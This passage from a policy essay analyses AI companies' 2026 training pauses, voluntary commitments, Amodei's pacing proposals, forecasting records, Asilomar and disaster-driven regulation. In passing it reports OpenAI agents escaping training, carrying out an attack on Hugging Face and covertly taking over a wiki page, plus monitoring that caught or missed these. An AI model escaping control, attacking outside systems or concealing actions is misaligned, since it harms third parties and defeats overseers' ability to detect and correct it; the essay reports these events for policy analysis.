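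北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) describes the September escape. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. In July, OpenAI took about a week to notice its agents' attack. The company's training had already penalised such escapes. After the September escape, it abandoned the affected training run and said it might have to pause again. ChatGPT stayed online throughout. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gives the date the pause ended and describes the later safeguards, which include a written safety argument for each model.

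These pauses count against the crudest version of the racing argument, in which no company ever slows down unless its rivals do. A two-week pause probably doesn't have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Rivals gain little ground in that time, while another escape could bring lawsuits or a government ban, so a company might pause for purely selfish reasons. A year-long pause would give rivals much more time to catch up or pull ahead.

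The pauses are weaker evidence that legislation can wait. Both followed a failure, and OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume. Proof that companies hold back in time would require a long pause that began before an accident and continued while a rival was catching up.

### Anthropic's November delay

On 30 November, Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model from November until at least January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Separately, the company paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved the classifiers that block misuse, and limited its staff's use of one model. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others.

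Amodei considers six weeks a lot in a race where the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The delay should therefore have hurt Anthropic, but its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. If investors thought the delay made the company more valuable, it was not much of a sacrifice. One morning's trading isn't enough to show that they did, since investors were also reacting to the rest of the announcement, and the shares had fallen below their initial price the week before.

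In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices help a company recruit staff and rivals then copy those practices. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them to choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. In game-theoretic terms, this would raise the payoff for restraint.

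Amodei's argument that caution helps a company recruit is the best reply to the claim that caution always puts a company at a competitive disadvantage, but it rests on his account of his own company's hiring. The argument is also more convincing when applied to publishing a safety report than to giving up a six-month lead. Amodei doesn't think the recruiting advantage is enough, since the same essay asks for legislation.

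### Whether companies kept earlier promises

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies voluntarily committed to the Biden White House that they would, among other things, test models before release, share information about risks and protect model weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over 50%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

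A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights without saying how, which can be sensible for security. But outsiders had no way to check, so even a promise the company had kept couldn't reassure its rivals. The assurance game requires verification, which the commitments didn't provide.

Companies made more specific promises at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. They agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risk below those thresholds. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve of the resulting frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%.

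Those criteria go well beyond what the companies had promised, so a score of 35% doesn't mean that a company broke 65% of its promises. However, the frameworks generally failed to specify the capability level at which the company would pause development, a finding that bears directly on the Seoul commitments. Companies have since revised several frameworks, in some cases weakening the promise to pause. On this record, voluntary commitments do seem to change behaviour, but least reliably where compliance is expensive or hard to see.

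### "Pacing the Frontier"

Employees of frontier developers published an open letter on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that countries would need to control the pace of automated AI development. They didn't ask any company to slow down immediately, propose a speed limit, or say who should decide when to impose one.

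The letter's signatories describe the racing problem in almost the same terms as the game. They say that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Nolan reports that the companies want neutral, government-backed verification so that everyone slows down together under the same rules.

The letter had 1,224 signatures a day after publication (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). In an early count, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's, including Google DeepMind. These are small minorities, but the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the request. xAI was absent, which matters because a single company that keeps racing can undo an agreement among the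 rest.

Mowshowitz thinks the narrow wording was a strength, because people could sign without agreeing on the size of the danger or on whether it was time to act. His reasoning repeats the lead-time argument that the tools have to exist before anyone needs them. The same wording makes the letter weak evidence of support for any particular law, since a signatory could oppose every speed limit on AI development proposed so far without contradicting it.

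### Amodei's two essays

Amodei was more specific in his essay of 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed three steps: placing independent evaluators inside every frontier developer, having democratic governments and industry jointly control the pace of AI, and coordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls. Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed the proposals within hours, according to Parekh, but Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic has since brought in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture.

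The November essay turned these ideas into five principles for legislation, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess a frontier model whenever they began training it or using it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** A government agency or licensed third party would test models, and the government could block a release or an internal training run.
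- **Embedded evaluators.** Developers would have to admit the outside evaluators that Amodei proposed in September.
- **A limit on recursive self-improvement.** Developers would wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one.
- **Pacing.** An agency would block the training or deployment of models that crossed capability thresholds without matching safeguards.

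Amodei had also considered pacing companies by capping the computing power they use to make models more capable. He prefers thresholds because a company can get past one by making its model safer. In a second essay titled *AI*, Parekh (2026) calls the combination of testing and pacing "something close to a license to train" and considers it the most far-reaching idea in the proposal. The combination is therefore open to the same objections as licensing, including the charge of regulatory capture, which David Sacks made.

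The waiting period would matter most if AI research became very fast. In the earlier example, where each round of improvement takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations of models would fit into two years. A 90-day wait after each generation would limit them to about four a year, however capable the models were, and a 60-day wait would limit them to about six.

Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period, which would allow up to 26 generations of models a year. A wait this short would do little to restrain an intelligence explosion, but it gives staff time to test each model before it affects the next. They may still use the model for safety and security research during the wait. A law requiring such a wait would also have to define "significantly more capable", or a developer could avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

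Altman and Greg Brockman published their own essay hours later. They proposed shared limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, which developers would raise only as safeguards proved effective. Parekh notes that they specified no role for government and no means of enforcement. If a developer gains by racing while the others hold back, as in the prisoner's dilemma, developers won't keep to a shared limit that no one enforces.

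### The White House accord

On 29 September, between Amodei's two essays, President Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for fixing problems.

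The accord creates no legal duties and sets no limit on speed. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu.

Outside auditors could supply some of the verification that the assurance game needs. The accord also covers xAI, which was missing from the July letter. But the auditors report to each company's own board, and unless rivals or the public learn the results, an audit can't convince one company that another is holding back. The accord also includes no penalty, so it wouldn't solve a prisoner's dilemma even if the auditors published everything.

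### Objections from both sides

People who want to ban recursive self-improvement consider pacing far too weak. More than 100 protesters demanded a ban outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day the company's shares began trading. Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted by Mowshowitz, calls the July letter "softpedaling". Soares says that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90% chance of destroying civilisation, and that officials would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed in the same way about its risk of collapse. He also doubts that security measures could contain a superintelligence that improves itself.

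If Soares is right, racing alone is worth very little, because the racer dies with everyone else. Companies that believed this would be in an assurance game, and verification might be enough to stop them. A company that didn't believe it would still see a payoff of 4, and only a penalty would deter it. Supporters of a ban therefore need both enforcement and the monitoring tools that the July signatories requested. But they can fairly object that companies may use the promise of future tools as a reason to keep racing.

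Opponents of new rules can point out that OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down in the autumn without any law requiring it, and that OpenAI rebuilt its monitoring within weeks, while the EU needed years to write its AI Act. A statute might also lock in safeguards that engineers would soon want to replace. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's November proposals met a "chilly reception" outside his company. Rules on training could heavily burden developers who publish their models' weights. In July, 235 companies signed a letter defending open-weight models, arguing that relying on a few closed ones creates single points of failure.

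This is a good argument for letting companies choose their own technical methods. It is a weaker argument against having any law, because the companies that slowed down are among those asking for one. They may have selfish reasons for asking, but their account of the competitive pressure doesn't depend on their good faith, since a purely selfish company would feel that pressure more strongly than a conscientious one.

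The harder objection concerns China, since an American law can't penalise a Chinese developer. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. If each 90-day wait delayed American progress by its full length and China didn't slow down, two to four waits would use up the lead. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues reply in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because Chinese developers train on the output of American models and may steal their designs. The lead would then shrink more slowly than that, but how much more slowly depends on how much China's progress relies on American models, which they don't estimate.

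## Foresight, and whether rules come only after a disaster

Forecasting means estimating which future will happen and when, while foresight means preparing for several plausible futures. An official who relies on a forecast might plan for AI that automates research in 2030. One who practises foresight would also ask what the government would need if that happened in 2027, or not until 2050. If a ministry gives the most likely of five futures a 30% chance and prepares only for that one, it has a 70% chance of preparing for the wrong future. A measure that helps in four of the five may be a better use of its money, even if it isn't the best measure for any of them.

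Forecasts are still useful alongside foresight, because a ministry can't prepare equally for everything. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, draws on ten of the centre's scenarios and recommends pairing scenario exercises with specific, quantified projections. It also illustrates a weakness of scenario exercises, because the ten scenarios all involve rapid transformation, whatever AI capabilities they assume. A government that relied on them would be poorly prepared for slow change.

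### Anticipatory governance and responsible innovation

The political scientist David Guston developed the idea of anticipatory governance while studying nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre. Guston's *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) defines it as a capacity, spread across society, to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". Guston's partial answer to Collingridge's dilemma is for people to get better at noticing a technology's effects and responding to them.

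In *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, Guston (2010) describes how a research centre at Arizona State University puts this into practice through three activities. The first is foresight. The centre held a scenario workshop with engineers who were building a table-top device to detect disease before symptoms appear, and the engineers changed the focus of their research as a result. The second is public engagement. In 2008 the centre organised panels of citizens in six places across the United States to discuss using nanotechnology to enhance human abilities. The third is integration, in which social scientists work alongside laboratory researchers. Guston thinks the three must go together, because citizens need scenarios to discuss and researchers need to know what citizens value.

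The evidence that this works comes mostly from the centre's own account. Its partners were also willing and had less to lose by changing direction than a company with billions of dollars invested in one kind of model.

Responsible innovation is a closely related approach. In a 2013 article, "Developing a framework for responsible innovation", Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten divided it into four parts. Anticipation means asking "what if?" before a technology is in wide use. Reflexivity means that researchers and funders examine their own assumptions and motives. Inclusion means giving other people a say, and responsiveness means changing course if the answers warrant it.

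The framework was applied to SPICE, a British project that studied cooling the planet with reflective particles. Its engineers planned to test the equipment by pumping water up a one-kilometre hose held aloft by a balloon. The water was harmless, but a review panel asked for more work on the wider implications, and the funder postponed the test in 2011. The project's leaders cancelled it the next year, citing the lack of rules for such experiments and a dispute over a patent. The case shows that a funder can make a project respond to wider concerns. Frontier AI developers mostly raise their own money, so no public funder has the same power over them.

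The philosopher Alfred Nordmann is a prominent critic of such exercises. In a 2007 article, "If and Then", he objected that people begin by saying "if this technology becomes possible" and end up treating it as something that will happen, which takes attention from present problems. In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, he also questions the seemingly obvious assumption that preparing for things to go wrong should be based on knowledge of the future. Urueña (2022) replies that Nordmann's criticism overlooks how much the forms of anticipation differ. The criticism applies to a government that writes detailed law for one imagined AI system, but much less to one that hires people who could respond to several.

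### What the record of predictions supports

People disagree about what the difficulty of predicting AI means for governing it. Some think that developers can predict it best, so governments should let them lead. Others note that developers' own systems keep surprising them, and infer that outsiders must prepare for what the companies will miss. People who would rather wait argue that legislators shouldn't try to predict where AI is going, because nobody can.

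Developers have an information advantage. According to Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026), they work with new models weeks before the public sees them, and have early training data on future models months in advance. If this makes them better forecasters, their past predictions should have been more accurate than other people's. The table lists five predictions whose dates have passed, made by developers, a well-known sceptic and forecasters who expected slow progress.

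| Prediction | Due | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022: a 2.3% chance that AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | End of 2025 | Two companies' systems did so in July 2025 | Too cautious |
| Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops models, March 2024: AI will probably be smarter than any single human "next year" | End of 2025 | Models beat experts at some tasks and failed at many ordinary ones | Too early |
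| Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, April 2024: offered to bet $1 million that Musk was wrong | End of 2025 | Musk was wrong | None |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Probably about half of merged code at Anthropic in October | Too early |
| Sam Altman, October 2025: an "intern-level" AI research assistant is plausible by September 2026 | September 2026 | OpenAI reached the goal by its own measurements | None, on OpenAI's definition |

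Amodei's prediction shows how much the verdict on a forecast can depend on definitions. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* checked it after seven months, charitably reading it as a prediction about Anthropic alone. AI wrote around 90% of the code on some teams, but the company average was more like 50%, counting lines merged into shared software. Including every throwaway script would bring the figure closer to 90%. Amodei told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then said this applied to many teams but "not uniformly". Redwood Research is more worried by the failure to admit that the prediction was wrong than by the error itself.

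Redwood Research expected the 90% mark to take 9 to 15 months instead. In March 2026, twelve months after Amodei's prediction, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) said the 90% figure might well be true of all new code. Its author had saved the prediction expecting to laugh at it. So Amodei was wrong about the date, but probably by months rather than years. Sceptics who took the missed deadline as proof that the claim was empty were also wrong.

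Altman's wording is in Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that in November, agents finished 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help and failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs models.

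These figures are consistent with the definition, which allows for human direction, but they show an intern that needs a lot of supervision. OpenAI also set the goal, defined success and measured the result. The prediction was partly a plan, because a company can assign staff and chips to meet its own target. Hitting that target is therefore weak evidence that the company can predict things it doesn't control.

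Counting hits and misses ignores how confident each forecaster was. A standard measure of surprise, −log₂(*p*), accounts for this by using the probability *p* that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A fair coin toss scores 1 bit, and a higher score means a worse error. Redwood Research reads Amodei as giving about a 65% chance of success within six months, so he gave the miss about 35%, which scores 1.5 bits. The superforecasters gave 2.3% to the result that occurred, which scores 5.4 bits, and AI experts in the same tournament gave it 8.6%, which scores 3.5 bits. By this measure, both cautious groups made larger errors than Amodei. But they answered many other questions, and someone who gives 2.3% to enough events should expect a few of them to happen.

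Outsiders can't check some other predictions. In April 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said AI would "maybe" do half the development on one project within the next year, according to Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025). Only Meta has the records that would show whether it did.

Five predictions are too few to rank the camps, and most of these became well known because they were bold. Still, the predictions weaken the argument for letting developers lead. Developers' extra information covers weeks or months, but governments need to look years ahead to prepare a law. That information is also more about what models can do than about what people will do with them. A developer that correctly predicts a model's score on a coding test may have no idea how the model will affect hospitals or elections.

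The argument from surprise has better support. OpenAI took about a week to notice the attack its agents carried out in July. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company hadn't disclosed it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes modern AI as "grown more than designed" and says the company is losing the ability to check a model's intentions by reading its written reasoning.

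Developers' surprise is a reason to prepare in ways that don't depend on prediction, such as reporting incidents quickly, practising a shutdown, and keeping backup systems for banks and power grids. It doesn't show that outsiders, who usually know less, would have predicted what developers did not.

The errors in the table are a good reason not to write a detailed rule for one predicted system, but they don't show that governments should wait. A government that waits is also relying on a forecast, that it will see dangers coming in time, and the errors are a reason to distrust that forecast too.

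### Asilomar

The best-known example of scientists restraining themselves before any harm occurred is the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA in Asilomar, California. Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different organisms. Researchers had begun to put foreign genes into bacteria that live in the human gut, and some feared creating a germ that could spread cancer or resist antibiotics.

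In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. One would have given bacteria new toxin genes or new antibiotic resistance, and the other would have given them DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause tumours. Researchers appear to have complied. About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar the following February and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions matched to the estimated danger.

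The precautions were physical containment, which ranged from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed rooms, and biological containment, which meant using bacteria too weakened to survive outside the laboratory. The conference recommended that scientists continue to postpone the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into guidelines for the research it funded.

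Researchers then tested the fears. In one experiment, published in 1979, they put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them. The altered bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH had started to relax its guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments or moved them to low levels of containment. Nobody has linked an epidemic to this research. Congress considered several bills in 1977 but passed none.

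Advocates of early action cite Asilomar because scientists paused on suspicion alone, resumed within months under graded rules, and loosened those rules as evidence arrived. It is an unusually good example of a reversible precaution because the guidelines weren't a statute, so the NIH could amend them without waiting for Congress.

Sceptics cite the same events as a false alarm. James Watson, who had signed the letter, came to regret it. The rules also slowed some researchers, though they didn't hold up the field for long. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene had to take its experiment to a high-containment laboratory in England, where contamination ruined it. But Genentech made human insulin the same year using synthetic DNA, which the guidelines treated less strictly, and the drug reached American patients in 1982.

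Later experiments suggest that there was little danger to begin with, so the absence of an epidemic doesn't show that the precautions prevented one. It doesn't show that the pause was a mistake either, because nobody had done those experiments in 1974, and seven months was a short delay in return for time to think.

People who trust developers to govern themselves can cite Asilomar too, because scientists led it. Critics reply that the organisers left out biological weapons and most of the ethical questions, and that few members of the public took part. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy in private. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held its own hearings in 1976 and temporarily stopped some of the work at Harvard and MIT.

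The comparison with AI is weakest on funding. Most of the biologists worked at universities and depended on public grants, which the NIH could withdraw. Berg wrote in 2008 that such an agreement would be much harder to reach once companies dominate a field. Participants at the Future of Life Institute's 2017 conference on AI at Asilomar agreed on a set of principles, but frontier AI development has no funder like the NIH that could make developers follow them. When OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026, no rival had to do the same.

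### The claim that rules need a disaster

Some people think these debates about foresight hardly matter, because governments impose serious rules only after a catastrophe. Stuart Russell has said that the chief executive of an AI company, whom he did not name, privately expects this. His second-hand account is weak evidence of what governments will do, but other executives seem to be planning on the same assumption.

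*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were rehearsing for the political reaction to a catastrophe. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. They believed regulation had no chance of passing at the time, but wanted to shape the rules US leaders would adopt after a catastrophe, mainly by educating members of Congress. OpenAI told Curi that it prepares for a range of scenarios and doesn't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

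Many industry insiders told Curi that they expected a major event within six to twelve months, another prediction that people can check, in this case by October 2027. They also believed that no rules can pass before such an event, which will be tested when the new Congress sits in January.

Russell draws a different conclusion from the same fear. In Computer Weekly's *AI safety cannot wait for a ‘Chernobyl moment’, experts warn*, he predicts that after a Chernobyl-scale disaster people would say "shut it down", and the trillions of dollars invested in AI would be wasted. If he is right, companies have a selfish reason to want rules early. The prediction is uncertain, because Italy closed its nuclear plants after Chernobyl but France kept building reactors.

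Some governments have made rules for AI before any AI catastrophe, so the claim that rules need a disaster is false if taken literally. The EU can have a frontier model withdrawn, and California and New York have passed their own laws. The claim fits the US federal government better. After the July incident, members of Congress wrote letters and the White House obtained a voluntary accord, but Congress passed no statute.

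People may also overestimate how often disasters cause laws, because they remember the laws that followed a disaster, while a law that prevents one leaves no event to remember. A fair test would also count disasters that led to no law and laws that passed without a disaster.

American drug law is the standard example for the claim that rules come only after a disaster. In 1933 the government backed a bill to replace the weak statute of 1906, but it stalled in Congress for years. In the autumn of 1937 a company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. No rule required safety testing, and officials could seize the drug only because its label called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. Congress passed the new law in June 1938, adding a requirement that companies show a drug to be safe before selling it.

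The same thing happened in 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years on a bill about drug prices and misleading claims, but opponents had weakened it. Then Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold widely abroad, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Congress revived Kefauver's bill and passed it within three months. The United States had largely escaped the harm because Frances Kelsey, a government reviewer, had used the 1938 law to keep the drug off the market.

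British rules on embryo research developed without a disaster. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in 1978. In 1982 the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock, which recommended in 1984 a licensing authority and a ban on keeping embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Doctors and research funders set up a voluntary licensing body in 1985, and Parliament made the system compulsory in 1990. Moral controversy created the pressure for rules, as deaths had in America. The law still came twelve years after the first birth. That would be far too slow if a danger from AI arrived as quickly as some people expect.

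A near miss, rather than a deadly disaster, may sometimes be enough to bring about international rules. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a ban on nuclear tests since 1958, and they signed a partial ban in August 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. CFG thinks international cooperation on AI might likewise become feasible only after serious incidents, although the July attack has so far led to no such agreement.

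### What a draft achieves if it passes only afterwards

A draft prepared in advance saves time after a disaster. Suppose a testing law would normally take a year to draft, a year to pass, and three years to put into effect, because officials have to write standards and train staff. If the draft is ready and a frightened legislature passes it in a month, the country still needs about three years, more than half of the original delay. A government that had also trained evaluators and begun work on standards could remove much of the rest, and it may not need a new statute for either step.

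Draft bills also influence what passes. Thalidomide was a safety problem, but the 1962 law's main innovation was requiring companies to prove their drugs worked, largely because Kefauver's bill was the one available. That rule turned out to be valuable. With AI, a legislature could just as easily pass a bill about chatbots after an attack on a power grid. Drafting bills for several kinds of disaster would make this less likely, and is a practical use for the scenarios that Guston and CFG recommend.

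Legislators in a crisis may also have little time to ask who wrote a bill. If the only detailed proposals come from AI companies, those proposals will have an advantage whether or not they serve the public. Companies that draft proposals in advance may be acting in good faith, since they know the technology and some of them want strict rules. But to give legislators an alternative, governments, universities and critics of the industry would need to have their own drafts ready.

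Rules that exist only as drafts do not protect the victims of the first disaster. A country might accept the damage from a cyberattack that shuts down banks for a week and improve its rules afterwards, as the United States did with drugs. Rules against irreversible harms, such as an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI, would have to be in force beforehand, though governments rarely manage that.
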